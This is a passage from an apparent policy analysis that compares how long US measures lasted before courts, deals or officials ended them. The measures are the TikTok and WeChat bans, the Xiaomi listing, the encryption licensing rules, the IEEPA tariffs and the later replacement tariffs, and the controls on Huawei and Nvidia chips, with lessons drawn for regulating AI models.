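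Trump had already determined in September 2025 that the arrangement met the law. He argued that the venture would run the algorithm itself, store sensitive data with an American company, and let outside security partners monitor the software. Adam Conner disagrees in the Center for American Progress' *The TikTok Deal Leaves Many Questions Unanswered* (2026). TikTok's global business will keep running advertising and e-commerce in the US, which he thinks is almost certainly a forbidden relationship. The licence for the algorithm is also hard to reconcile with the law's ban on cooperating over it, although retraining the algorithm may weaken the connection. The investors have not published the full terms, and the act leaves the decision to the president. Conner doubts that anyone except perhaps TikTok could sue over that decision, so a court may never rule on whether the deal is legal.

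The 2026 deal still achieved more than the 2020 orders, because it leaves ByteDance with less than a fifth of the ownership, where the 2020 proposal left it with a majority. The government never enforced the law, but the law helped to bring about the deal because the prohibition would have returned if the talks had failed and no new order had followed.

### Xiaomi's 57 days

The Defense Department put Xiaomi on a list of "Communist Chinese military companies" on 14 January 2021, six days before Trump left office. A 1998 law required the department to name firms that the Chinese military owned or controlled. The list had few consequences until November 2020, when Trump used IEEPA to bar Americans from buying shares in the companies on it. The ban on buying Xiaomi shares was due to begin on 15 March 2021, and Americans who already owned them would have until January 2022 to sell.

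Xiaomi sued on 29 January. In *Xiaomi Corp. v. Department of Defense*, Judge Rudolph Contreras in Washington granted an injunction on 12 March, 57 days after the listing and three days before the ban on buying was due to start. He found that the department had little evidence. The department had relied on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and artificial intelligence, which are ordinary interests for a maker of consumer electronics, and on a state award to the company's founder, which hundreds of other entrepreneurs had also received. The new administration chose not to fight on and agreed with Xiaomi to end the case. The judge vacated the listing on 25 May, 131 days after it began.

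The investment ban on Xiaomi therefore never took effect. Xiaomi's shares still fell by about a tenth on the first trading day after the announcement, before the ban was due to start on 15 March. In June 2021 Biden replaced the scheme with a new list run by the Treasury and left Xiaomi off it.

Xiaomi won because the judge could review whether the department had explained its decision and supported it with facts. He could do so because nothing exempted the 1998 law from the APA. The export control act bars that kind of review, so the Xinjiang spinning mill in *Changji Esquel* could not get it. If Commerce had put Xiaomi on the Entity List with equally weak evidence, the company would probably have stayed there much longer.

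### Encryption rules that outlived a court defeat

In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon. The State Department required a licence to export it, and officials counted publishing the code online as an export, because foreigners could download it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The department told him in 1992 that he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. According to Mark and Scher, he argued that the rules stopped him from teaching his method, presenting it at conferences or publishing it in journals.

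A federal judge in San Francisco agreed with Bernstein in December 1996 that the State Department's licensing scheme was a prior restraint on speech. But President Clinton had transferred commercial encryption to the Commerce Department a month earlier, and Commerce issued its own licensing rules at the end of December. Bernstein had to amend his case to challenge the new rules, and he won again on 25 August 1997.

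That victory changed almost nothing for anyone else. The judge thought the legal questions so new that she limited her injunction to Bernstein and people who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. The court stayed even this narrow order while the government appealed. An appeals panel upheld the ruling by two votes to one in May 1999, but in September the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges, and the panel's opinion lost its force as a precedent.

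On 14 January 2000, Commerce relaxed the rules so that people could generally publish encryption source code without a licence if they notified the government. The change came more than three years after the first ruling that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional, and more than seven after State's first answer to Bernstein. The White House had announced it in September 1999, two weeks before the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case, so the appeal alone did not force it. American software companies had complained for years that foreign competitors were selling strong encryption that they could not, and members of Congress from both parties had sponsored bills to loosen the rules. The lawsuit added to the pressure, and the government had a reason to settle its policy before a larger panel could rule against it.

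The courts also disagreed about whether the licensing scheme was lawful, which helps to explain the delay. In 1996 a judge in Washington dismissed a similar challenge by an engineer, Philip Karn. In 1998 a judge in Ohio upheld the rules against Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. An appeals court revived Junger's claim in April 2000, after Commerce had already relaxed the rules.

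### What decided how long each measure lasted

| Measure | Announced | Due to bind | What stopped it | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeChat ban | 6 Aug 2020 | 20 Sept 2020 | Court, 19 Sept 2020 | 0 days |
| TikTok app-store ban | 6 Aug 2020 | 27 Sept 2020 | Court, 27 Sept 2020 | 0 days |
| TikTok hosting ban | 6 Aug 2020 | 12 Nov 2020 | Court, 30 Oct 2020 | 0 days |
| Order to sell TikTok | 14 Aug 2020 | 12 Nov 2020 | Government rewrote it, 25 Sept 2025 | Five years on the books, never enforced |
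| Xiaomi investment ban | 14 Jan 2021 | 15 Mar 2021 | Court, 12 Mar 2021 | 0 days |
| TikTok divestiture law | April 2024 | 19 Jan 2025 | President, 20 Jan 2025 | 1 day; app stores complied for 25 |
| Orders not to enforce that law | 20 Jan 2025 | Same day | Deal, 22 Jan 2026 | 367 days |
| Encryption licensing, from Bernstein's first refusal | 1992 | Already in force | Government, 14 Jan 2000 | Over 7 years |

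Legal strength alone did not decide how long these measures lasted. The divestiture law had the strongest legal basis but the shortest window, while the orders suspending it had the weakest basis and the longest window. Legal weakness does explain the four windows of zero length, where judges found that the government had probably broken a statute, had too little evidence or had raised serious First Amendment doubts. But in each of those cases, someone with money or a livelihood at stake also sued quickly, the law allowed a judge to review the decision, and the measure had a future start date. The encryption rules and the suspension of the TikTok law each lacked at least one of these conditions.

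The WeChat ban and the encryption rules fared differently mostly because the two courts' orders differed in scope. Both judges found a free speech problem, and the case against the encryption rules was at least as strong, since the Bernstein judge gave a final ruling while the WeChat judge found only serious questions. The WeChat judge blocked the ban nationwide because WeChat is a network, and protecting only some users would not have restored it for any of them. The Bernstein injunction covered one program, so the licensing scheme stayed in force for everyone else. Since *CASA*, courts are more likely to grant narrow relief like Bernstein's, although the WeChat judge's reasoning would probably still justify a nationwide block.

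Political will mattered most where courts left officials a choice. The government could have enforced the order to sell TikTok after 2020 and the divestiture law after January 2025, but it enforced neither. It could also have defended the Xiaomi listing on appeal. The change of president helps explain why the app bans and the Xiaomi listing ended, since Biden's administration inherited both and had little reason to spend effort on them. It cannot explain the pause on the TikTok law, because Trump ordered that pause himself after trying to ban the app in 2020.

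Every measure in the table that a court stopped had a delayed start date, which gave its targets between six weeks and three months to prepare a case. Officials who want to buy time with a legally weak order would therefore need it to take effect immediately. Even then, the TikTok and WeChat suits suggest it would last only weeks if the target sues and a judge can review the merits. Measures lasted longer when courts granted only narrow relief, when review was limited or when few were willing to sue. These are only a few cases, and all of them became known because somebody fought them. Including orders that companies obeyed without a fight would probably lengthen the average.

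## Do the effects outlast the control? The emergency tariffs of 2025

President Trump signed the first of his emergency tariffs on 1 February 2025, and customs officers began collecting them on Chinese goods three days later. The tariffs rested on IEEPA, the statute also used for the failed bans on TikTok and WeChat, and the courts rejected them too. Importers paid them for 385 days, including 272 days after a court first ruled them illegal. The government has since repaid most of the money, but repayment does not reopen a firm that closed because it ran out of cash in the meantime.

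### Thirteen months in force

Trump declared two emergencies, one over illegal drugs and one over trade deficits. Under the first, he put duties of 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10% on most goods from China. Under the second, he put duties of at least 10% on imports from every trading partner, with higher rates for dozens of them. The rates then changed quickly. According to Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the trade-deficit duty on Chinese goods rose from 34% to 84% in April 2025 and to 125% a day later, which brought the total on most of them to 145%.

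| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 Feb 2025 | Duties on Chinese goods begin |
| 28 | 4 Mar 2025 | Duties on Canadian and Mexican goods begin |
| 60 | 5 Apr 2025 | A 10% duty on goods from nearly all countries begins |
| 113 | 28 May 2025 | Trade court rules the tariffs illegal |
| 114 | 29 May 2025 | Appeals court pauses that ruling |
| 126 | 10 June 2025 | Appeals court grants a stay for the whole appeal |
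| 206 | 29 Aug 2025 | Appeals court also rules against the tariffs, which stay in force |
| 274 | 5 Nov 2025 | Supreme Court hears the case |
| 381 | 20 Feb 2026 | Supreme Court rules against the tariffs |
| 385 | 24 Feb 2026 | Customs stops collecting them |

The challengers acted quickly. Five small businesses, led by the wine importer V.O.S. Selections, sued in the Court of International Trade on 14 April 2025, and 12 states brought a similar case. The court issued its final judgment 44 days after the businesses filed, permanently blocking the tariffs and giving the government ten days to comply. If nothing else had happened, the tariffs would have ended in early June, after about four months.

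The next day, however, the government asked the Federal Circuit, in *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* (2025), for an immediate pause, and the court granted one. On 10 June the court extended the pause for the length of the appeal and agreed to have its full bench hear the case straight away, instead of the usual panel of three. Even on this faster schedule, the two appeals took nearly nine months. The pause therefore accounts for about 70% of the window, and probably for a larger share of the money, because the higher rates for individual countries began only on 7 August.

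A second case also left the tariffs in place. Learning Resources, a maker of educational toys, and a sister company won a preliminary injunction in Washington on 29 May from Judge Contreras, who had blocked the Xiaomi ban in 2021. The injunction covered only those two companies, and he suspended it during the appeal. The Supreme Court later held that his court had no jurisdiction because tariff cases belong in the trade court.

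Judges who thought the tariffs unlawful let the government go on collecting them, probably in part because money is easy to return. Government lawyers argued that importers would get refunds with interest if the government lost, so waiting would not harm importers irreparably. The court did not explain in its stay order how much weight it gave this argument. The legal question was also closer than the final result suggests, since four of the eleven appeals judges and three of the nine justices would have upheld the tariffs.

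### What the justices disagreed about

IEEPA lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. The government's case for the tariffs depended on those two words, which are separated by sixteen others in the statute. The government conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime.

Six justices held that the phrase does not cover tariffs. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and a tariff is a tax that American importers pay. IEEPA lists nine things a president may do to foreign transactions, such as investigate, block or prohibit them, but does not mention tariffs or duties, although Congress names duties in its trade laws. The government could not name another statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, regulates share trading but cannot tax it. The same clause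 of IEEPA covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the law unconstitutional.

The six justices in the majority disagreed about whether to apply the major questions doctrine. Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on it, noting that no president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in half a century. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case.

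Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, answered that to regulate something is to control it or adjust it by rule, and that a tariff does this to imports. In 1971 President Nixon put a 10% surcharge on most imports. The government defended it under IEEPA's predecessor, which contained the same phrase, and an appeals court upheld it. Congress then reused the phrase in IEEPA in 1977. Kavanaugh also thought it odd that, under the majority's reading, a president could block every import from China but could not charge a tariff of one dollar. Roberts replied that a single ruling from a specialised court had not settled what the phrase meant, and that tariffs differ in kind from the statute's other powers because they raise revenue.

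The dispute is over whether a tariff is a mild trade restriction or a tax. If it is a restriction, a president who may ban imports should also be allowed to charge for them, but if it is a tax, the power to ban imports does not authorize it. The majority declined to say what else a president may do under the phrase, and it left the power to block transactions intact, so an IEEPA order forbidding dealings in an AI model would not fail for the reason the tariffs did.

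### The money that came back

The ruling did not mention refunds. Kavanaugh had warned that paying them would be a "mess", and for the first weeks nobody knew who would get them or how. Customs built an online system to handle claims and made its first payments around 11 May 2026, 80 days after the ruling. By 31 July it had refunded about $100 billion, including interest, according to a court filing described in Xinhua's *Trump administration hands back 100 billion USD in tariff refunds* (2026). *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds* (Rogelberg, 2026) put the total at more than $115 billion as of August, out of $166 billion collected. That is roughly two thirds, or slightly less without the interest.

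The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, had used the tariff rates on each product and country to estimate that refunds could reach $175 billion. The estimate was only about 5% above the amount collected, so the size of the bill was predictable, though it was harder to predict who would receive the money.

More than 330,000 importers paid the duties, and thousands of them are still waiting for refunds. Rogelberg describes small businesses that ran into technical errors, filed the wrong paperwork or had imported through a larger company that was the official importer. Judge Richard Eaton, who hears all the refund cases at the trade court, ruled in March 2026 that every importer who had paid was entitled to a refund, and in April he ordered refunds for all. The administration wants to pay only those who sued, which would limit refunds much as *CASA*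 limited injunctions. It argues on appeal that Supreme Court precedent bars universal refunds, according to Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ*.

Importers' lawyers have responded with a class action, the route that *CASA* left open. Eaton's court certified the class on 8 October 2026, and on 10 November the lawyers asked for an order that would pay every member automatically. The government has until 9 December to answer. Waiting for the outcome is risky because the first deadlines for suing over duties that customs has already made final are approaching, as the trade lawyer Finkelstein warns companies in *Why Importers Should Assess IEEPA Refund Claims Now*.

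A refund also goes to whoever paid the duty to customs, who may not have borne the cost. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in February 2026 that American firms and consumers had borne nearly 90% of the cost of the 2025 tariffs, including tariffs imposed under other statutes. They compared changes in tariff rates with changes in the prices that foreign sellers charged before duty, product by product and country by country. Those prices barely fell as tariff rates rose, which suggests that foreign sellers absorbed little of the cost.

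The method measures what crossed the border, so it cannot show how importers and shoppers split the American share. A shopper who paid more for a pushchair in 2025 cannot claim a refund from customs. Some of the refunded money is going to consumers, according to CBS News' *How consumers can get a refund for Trump tariffs* (2026), but an importer that raised its prices may keep both the extra revenue and the refund.

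### What a refund could not restore

Some importers needed the money in 2025. If a small firm with $200,000 in the bank received a $300,000 duty bill that June and could not borrow the difference, it could go bankrupt, and a full refund with interest a year later would go to its creditors. Learning Resources' chief executive said its duties would rise from $2.3 million in 2024 to about $100 million in 2025 if the 145% rate stayed, but the rate fell in May after a truce with China. Nobody has a reliable count of the firms that closed because of the tariffs, since a bankruptcy filing does not separate the effect of one tax from those of high interest rates or weak sales.

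Other firms sold their rights to any refund. WIRED reported in July 2025 that investors were offering importers 20 to 30 cents for each dollar of duty they might recover. A firm that accepted 25 cents permanently lost the other 75, even though the Supreme Court later agreed that it had owed nothing. The low price also suggests that few buyers expected to be paid quickly and in full.

Tariffs also moved supply chains. Census Bureau figures show that US imports of goods from China fell by about 30% in 2025, while imports from Vietnam and Taiwan grew. The emergency tariffs sharply and suddenly raised the cost of keeping supply chains in China, but they explain only part of the fall, because Chinese goods also faced older duties from Trump's first term.

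Whether a temporary tariff has a lasting effect on suppliers depends more on how long firms expect it to last than on how long it actually lasts. Suppose moving production from China to Vietnam costs an importer $2 million once and saves it $1.5 million a year in duty. If the importer expects the tariff to end within a year, it stays in China and pays the duty. If it expects the tariff to last three years, it moves. It can't recover the $2 million if a court later strikes down the tariff, so it will move back only if China has become cheap enough to justify paying for a second move. A tariff that everyone expects to end soon can therefore raise a great deal of revenue without moving many factories.

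Trump replaced the emergency tariffs on the day they ended, so American buyers never had a period without new tariffs in which to reconsider. That makes it hard to tell how many suppliers would have gone back.

The tariffs also led foreign governments to make concessions, some before the duties applied to them. On 3 February 2025 Trump postponed the tariffs on Canada and Mexico by a month, after Mexico agreed to send 10,000 troops to the border and Canada agreed to appoint an official to lead its work against fentanyl.

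In July 2025, two months after the trade court became the first court to rule against the tariffs, Japan and the European Union each accepted a 15% duty on most of their exports to the US and promised large investments there. The government told the justices that agreements reached because of the tariffs could be worth $15 trillion. That figure is a sum of promises, many of them spread over years, and gives little indication of what the countries would have invested anyway.

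The emergency tariffs were only part of the pressure that produced these deals. Japan cared most about its car exports, which faced duties under a different law, section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. Both governments also knew that Trump could use other tariff statutes. The Supreme Court's ruling did not cancel the agreements, although Kavanaugh warned that it could unsettle them. If they last, it will be partly because the United States can still threaten tariffs under other laws.

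According to Rogelberg, the tariffs were also among the complaints about prices that hurt Republicans in the November 2026 midterm elections.

### Three statutes in a row

On the day of the ruling, Trump announced new duties and signed *Ending Certain Tariff Actions* (2026), an executive order that ended the IEEPA duties. Customs stopped collecting the old duties at 12:00 a.m. on 24 February, according to Cargo Systems Messaging Service's *Ending Collection of International Emergency Economic Powers Act Duties* (2026). A worldwide tariff of 10% under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 began the same day.

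No president had used section 122 for tariffs before. It allows tariffs of up to 15% for 150 days to deal with "fundamental international payments problems", and only Congress can extend them. Small businesses and a group of states sued, arguing that a trade deficit is not the kind of payments problem the law describes. In May the trade court agreed by two votes to one.

The trade court's injunctions protected only a few parties, including the state of Washington, the spice seller Burlap and Barrel and the toy company Basic Fun, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026). Other importers still had to pay. On 11 June the appeals court stayed even those injunctions, finding that the government was "likely to succeed on the merits" (ABC News, *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now*, 2026). The tariffs remained in force for the 43 days they had left.

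Congress did not extend the tariffs when the 150 days ran out on 24 July. Trump replaced them with a third set, which took effect just as the second expired, according to ABC News' *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* (2026). The new duties are 10% to 12.5% on 60 trading partners that supply 99% of US imports, officially because those partners do too little to keep out goods made with forced labour. The legal basis is section 301 of the 1974 act, which allows tariffs against countries whose trade practices are "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory".

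| Legal basis | Began | Ended | Days | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | 4 Feb 2025 | 24 Feb 2026 | 385 | Supreme Court |
| Section 122 | 24 Feb 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 150 | Limit in the statute |
| Section 301 (forced labour) | 24 July 2026 | No end date set | | Lapses after four years unless renewed |

By the time the third set began, Trump had kept tariffs on doubtful legal authority in force for 535 days without a gap. Each time he switched statutes, challengers had to start again with new arguments and face new stays. The Section 122 tariffs also expired before the appeal was over, so the courts could no longer end them early and could only decide whether importers should get refunds.

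The third set of tariffs has a stronger legal basis. Section 301 requires an investigation, consultation with the country concerned and published findings, and the tariffs Trump imposed under it on China in his first term survived in court. Critics call the new justification a pretext. Richard Neal, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles trade, said it was "too convenient to be taken seriously". AP's *US tariff hikes linked to claims of foreign forced labor* (2026) reported that Australia's trade minister called the tariffs "completely unjustified". Brazil plans a complaint to the World Trade Organization, though it may achieve little. The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) argues that the organisation's rules can no longer reliably restrain such tariffs, which leaves American law to restrain them.

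According to a US official, India and others tightened their forced labour rules in response to the tariffs the administration proposed in June, and India's tariff rate dropped from 12.5% to 10%. This is an ordinary kind of lasting effect, produced by a measure that had gone through its required procedure.

Neither of the replacement statutes gave the president the freedom he had claimed under IEEPA, which was to set any rate on any country overnight, as he did with the 145% rate on China in April 2025. Section 122 limited him to 15% for 150 days. Section 301 has neither limit, but it requires an investigation first. Wiseman (2026) reports in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall* that customs revenue from all tariffs peaked at more than $31.4 billion in October 2025 and fell to $22 billion in both March and April 2026. The March figure was still about 70% of the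 peak, a month after the president had lost his main legal authority. Kavanaugh had predicted something like this, writing that the president had "checked the wrong statutory box".

The sequence is the closest real example of the argument for buying time, in which a weak order stays in force while officials prepare a stronger one. It also shows a weakness in that argument. The US trade representative opened the forced labour investigations only in March 2026, after the defeat, and finished them in under five months. Officials could have done the same work at any point in the previous year, but they had little reason to hurry while the emergency tariffs were in force.

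### What carries over to a technology control

The tariffs stayed in force for so long partly because the government could refund them with interest. Most technology controls cause losses that can't be refunded. If an order stops a company from releasing an AI model, the company loses customers and perhaps its lead over rivals. It can therefore make a much stronger claim of irreparable harm than an importer can, so a judge is more likely to grant an injunction and less likely to stay it. The government can argue in turn that a dangerous capability cannot be recalled once released, and judges defer to such claims when national security is involved. Both sides would be claiming permanent harm, which was hardly true in the tariff case.

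A technology control harms a company mainly by delaying it, and that delay is also the control's main benefit to people who want to slow AI down. Refunding a tariff reverses most of its direct effect. The closest equivalent for a delayed developer is catching up after the control ends, but nobody can order that, and neither the government nor the company can know in advance how much of the lost time the developer will make up.

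Gaps between legal bases also matter more for technology. If the section 122 tariffs had started a week late, the Treasury would have lost a few billion dollars and then collected tariffs as usual. But if a ban on releasing a model's weights lapsed for even a day, the developer could publish them, and a new order could not recall the copies. A model that stays on its developer's servers is easier to control again because the company can switch it off, though users keep whatever they made with it or learned from it. Officials who planned to move from one weak legal authority to another would need the second order ready before the first one ended.

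They would also need a second authority. Kavanaugh listed five other laws a president might use to impose tariffs, and Congress had written all of them with import restrictions in mind. Mark and Scher, by contrast, concluded that no existing law lets an agency license frontier models. A president who lost a case over an AI order could still try the export control act or the Defense Production Act, but neither was written for that purpose. He would probably have fewer laws to fall back on than Trump had for his tariffs.

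## Do export controls work in the time they have? Huawei and advanced chips

Courts ended the emergency tariffs, but no court has blocked any of the main US controls on Huawei or on sales of advanced chips to China. The export control act leaves judges little to review, so companies that lose money under it usually lobby instead of suing. Officials still change the controls often. They have withdrawn some within weeks to help an American company or secure a trade deal, and tightened others after Chinese buyers found a way around them. Chip controls also take a long time to hurt buyers, who keep using the chips they already own.

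### Sixteen months before Huawei lost its chips

The Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 affiliates on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, a few months after federal prosecutors charged the company with evading sanctions on Iran. Officials would normally refuse a licence to supply Huawei. Four days later, the department issued a temporary licence that let Huawei's existing customers keep their networks and phones running. It lasted 90 days at first, but officials extended it five times, and it lapsed on 13 August 2020.

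The listing also missed the chips that mattered most to Huawei. It covered foreign-made goods only if US content made up more than a quarter of their value. Huawei designed its own phone processors, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, kept making them. On 15 May 2020 BIS began to require a licence for Huawei-designed chips made abroad with American tools or software, which almost every advanced chip factory uses. Huawei could still have bought chips designed by other companies, so on 17 August BIS extended the rule to nearly all chips that depend on American technology. TSMC had until 14 September 2020, 487 days after the listing, to finish orders already in production.

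Huawei used the time to stock up. It spent about $23 billion on chips, components and materials in 2019, 73% more than the year before, according to the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. The Commerce Department also allowed some sales, such as Qualcomm's 4G phone chips, but not its 5G ones. Between November 2020 and April 2021 the department approved 113 licences worth about $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers, according to documents that a House committee released, though suppliers may not have shipped that much.

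Huawei did go to court, though over related restrictions. In March 2019 it challenged a law that stopped federal agencies from buying its equipment, arguing that Congress had punished it without a trial. A federal judge in Texas rejected the claim in February 2020. In June 2021 an appeals court upheld a rule that barred telecoms carriers from spending federal subsidies on equipment from companies that regulators considered a security threat. Huawei had one small success, in a suit over equipment that officials had seized on its way back to China. It dropped the case in September 2019 after they returned the equipment.

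### Huawei's fall and recovery

Huawei's revenue rose by 19% in 2019 and by about 4% in 2020, to 891 billion yuan, even though the company was on the Entity List. It fell by 29% in 2021, the first full year without TSMC. Revenue from phones and other consumer products halved, from 483 billion yuan to 243 billion. Phone sales fell from 240 million in 2019 to roughly 35 million in 2021. Part of that drop came from the loss of Honor, a budget brand that Huawei sold in November 2020 because the brand could no longer get parts.

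Huawei's phone sales outside China suffered sooner. The listing stopped Google from supplying its apps for new Huawei models in 2019, and few Europeans wanted a phone without them. Losing software from a single American supplier hurt sales within weeks, while the chip controls took more than a year to have an effect.

In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, whose main chip came from SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer that was also on the Entity List. The phone surprised many American officials, who had thought SMIC was years away from making such a chip in quantity. SMIC made it with a process the industry calls 7-nanometre, so it was still less advanced than the 5-nanometre TSMC chip in Huawei's 2020 flagship. Huawei's revenue recovered to 862 billion yuan in 2024 and about 880 billion in 2025, close to the 2020 peak. The research firm IDC ranked Huawei first in the Chinese phone market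 in 2025, with about 47 million phones.

Huawei's Ascend AI chips are probably a bigger business than they would have been without the controls. The company has shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems that join many AI chips together, to more than 370 customers, according to *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report. It plans two new chips for 2027. The one for training models is due three quarters earlier than planned, but Huawei admits it cannot meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

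The Russian trade site ServerNews reports in *Глава Huawei* (2026) that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. That is an easy standard to meet, because Nvidia could sell few advanced chips there for most of 2026.

As of 5 December 2026, the listing is still in force after 2,760 days, longer than any other control in these cases. It also did the most lasting damage, mainly to Huawei's phone business abroad. That damage depended on the 2020 rules on foreign-made chips, and officials took a year to learn that the original listing was not enough.

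### Chip rules and their reversals

BIS began to restrict AI chips on 26 August 2022, when it told Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, by letter that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. A public rule followed on 7 October, and its limits on chips took effect two weeks later. The rule covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, so officials hoped that slower connections would make Chinese clusters much less useful.

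Nvidia responded by selling the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips but kept the full processing speed of the A100 and H100. Customers could make up for much of the difference with better software. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, most of them for delivery in 2024. BIS replaced the connection test with a processing-power test in its rule of 17 October 2023. It gave the industry 30 days to comply, but then told Nvidia to comply from 23 October, a year and two days after the original limits had taken effect.

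The chips already in China stayed there. In December 2024, 14 months after Nvidia had to stop selling H800 chips to China, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model it had trained on 2,048 of them. V3's quality and low cost startled American investors.

The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, the Biden administration's last and most ambitious chip rule, sorted the world into tiers, limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, and put the first US export control on model weights. BIS explained at the time that the rule took effect on publication but that exporters had 120 days to comply with most of it. On 13 May 2025, two days before that deadline, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS objected that the rule would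 harm relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", the compliance firm Kharon reported.

The main duties therefore never took effect, like the bans on TikTok and WeChat, though this time nobody had to sue. The delay gave chipmakers and foreign governments four months to lobby a new administration. BIS did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026, and for 18 months companies were unsure which parts still applied.

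Meanwhile, on 9 April 2025, BIS told Nvidia by letter that the H20, a weaker chip the company had designed to fit under the 2023 limits, also needed a licence. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use, and estimated that it lost $10.5 billion in sales over two quarters. On 14 July, 96 days after the letter, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the change to talks with China over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed. The first licences came in August, after Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China.

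By then Beijing no longer wanted the chips. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over supposed security flaws and discouraged companies from buying. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick had offended Chinese leaders by talking about selling enough chips to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025. The licence requirement had lasted about three months, but Nvidia did not regain the market.

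Trump went further in December 2025 and said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. BIS carried this out in a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, which replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. A seller had to show that the exports would not make any American customer wait longer, and it could ship to China no more than half of what it sold for use in the US. The policy covered only chips shipped from the United States. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, Nvidia had to bring the chips to America for testing before sending them to China, and the government collected a 25% tariff when they entered the country. Charging an import tariff probably avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes, which the 15% payment for H20s had seemed to breach.

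Sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were slow to start. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that US licences had reached more buyers by July 2026 but deliveries were still negligible. ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips in August, seven months after the rule, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. American officials had apparently allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing wanted most of them to stay outside the mainland.

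On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced, without giving a reason, that the company was no longer shipping H200s to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters report. About 600,000 were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, though several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

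BIS issued another rule in the same week. Until then, Chinese companies that could not buy banned chips could often rent them in data centres in Malaysia or Singapore. From 19 November 2026, sellers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a whole data centre or to several linked ones. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s, which is small for training a leading model. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

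The new rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American buyers. This restores part of the worldwide control that the administration had dropped 18 months earlier. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than its own staff, had written the rule.

| Control | Began to bind | What changed it | Days |
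|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Entity List entry | 16 May 2019 | Still in force | 2,760 |
| Near-ban on chips of H200 strength | 26 Aug 2022 | BIS eased it, 15 Jan 2026 | 1,238 |
| October 2022 chip limits | 21 Oct 2022 | BIS tightened them, 23 Oct 2023 | 367 |
| H20 licence requirement | 9 Apr 2025 | Government promised licences, 14 July 2025 | 96 |
| AI Diffusion rule, main duties | Due 15 May 2025 | BIS withdrew them, 13 May 2025 | 0 |
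| Letters on chip-design software | 23 May 2025 | Trade truce with China, 2 July 2025 | 40 |
| Listing of firms that listed firms control | 29 Sept 2025 | Trade truce suspended it, 10 Nov 2025 | 42 |
| Remote-access rule | 19 Nov 2026 | Still in force | 16 |

The day counts for controls still in force run to 5 December 2026. Five of the eight controls lasted about a year or less, and the government or a deal with China ended each of them.

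The law that protects these controls from court challenges also makes them easy to undo. BIS used the same exemption from public notice and comment to tighten the rules and, in a single day, to ease them for the H200. A president can drop a chip control without delay and with little risk of a lawsuit, since companies that gain from the change will not sue. Despite its legal protection, an export control therefore lasts only as long as successive officials want to keep it.

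### Why a chip control takes effect late

A developer that is banned from buying new chips can keep using the ones it has. Suppose two developers each own 100,000 chips and double that number every year. If the US cuts one of them off completely, its rival will have 120,000 chips after 96 days, and the banned developer will have about 17% fewer. After three years, the rival will have 800,000 and the banned developer will still have 100,000. These growth rates are invented, but the example shows why a ban has little effect after three months and a large one after three years.

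Stockpiling can cancel the effect of a short ban. The Information reported that Chinese firms ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, before BIS sent its April letter. They also stockpiled chipmaking machines. China's share of sales at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, rose from 8% in early 2023 to 46% that autumn, shortly before new Dutch export limits applied in full. Each announcement, leak or delayed start date gives buyers more time to stock up.

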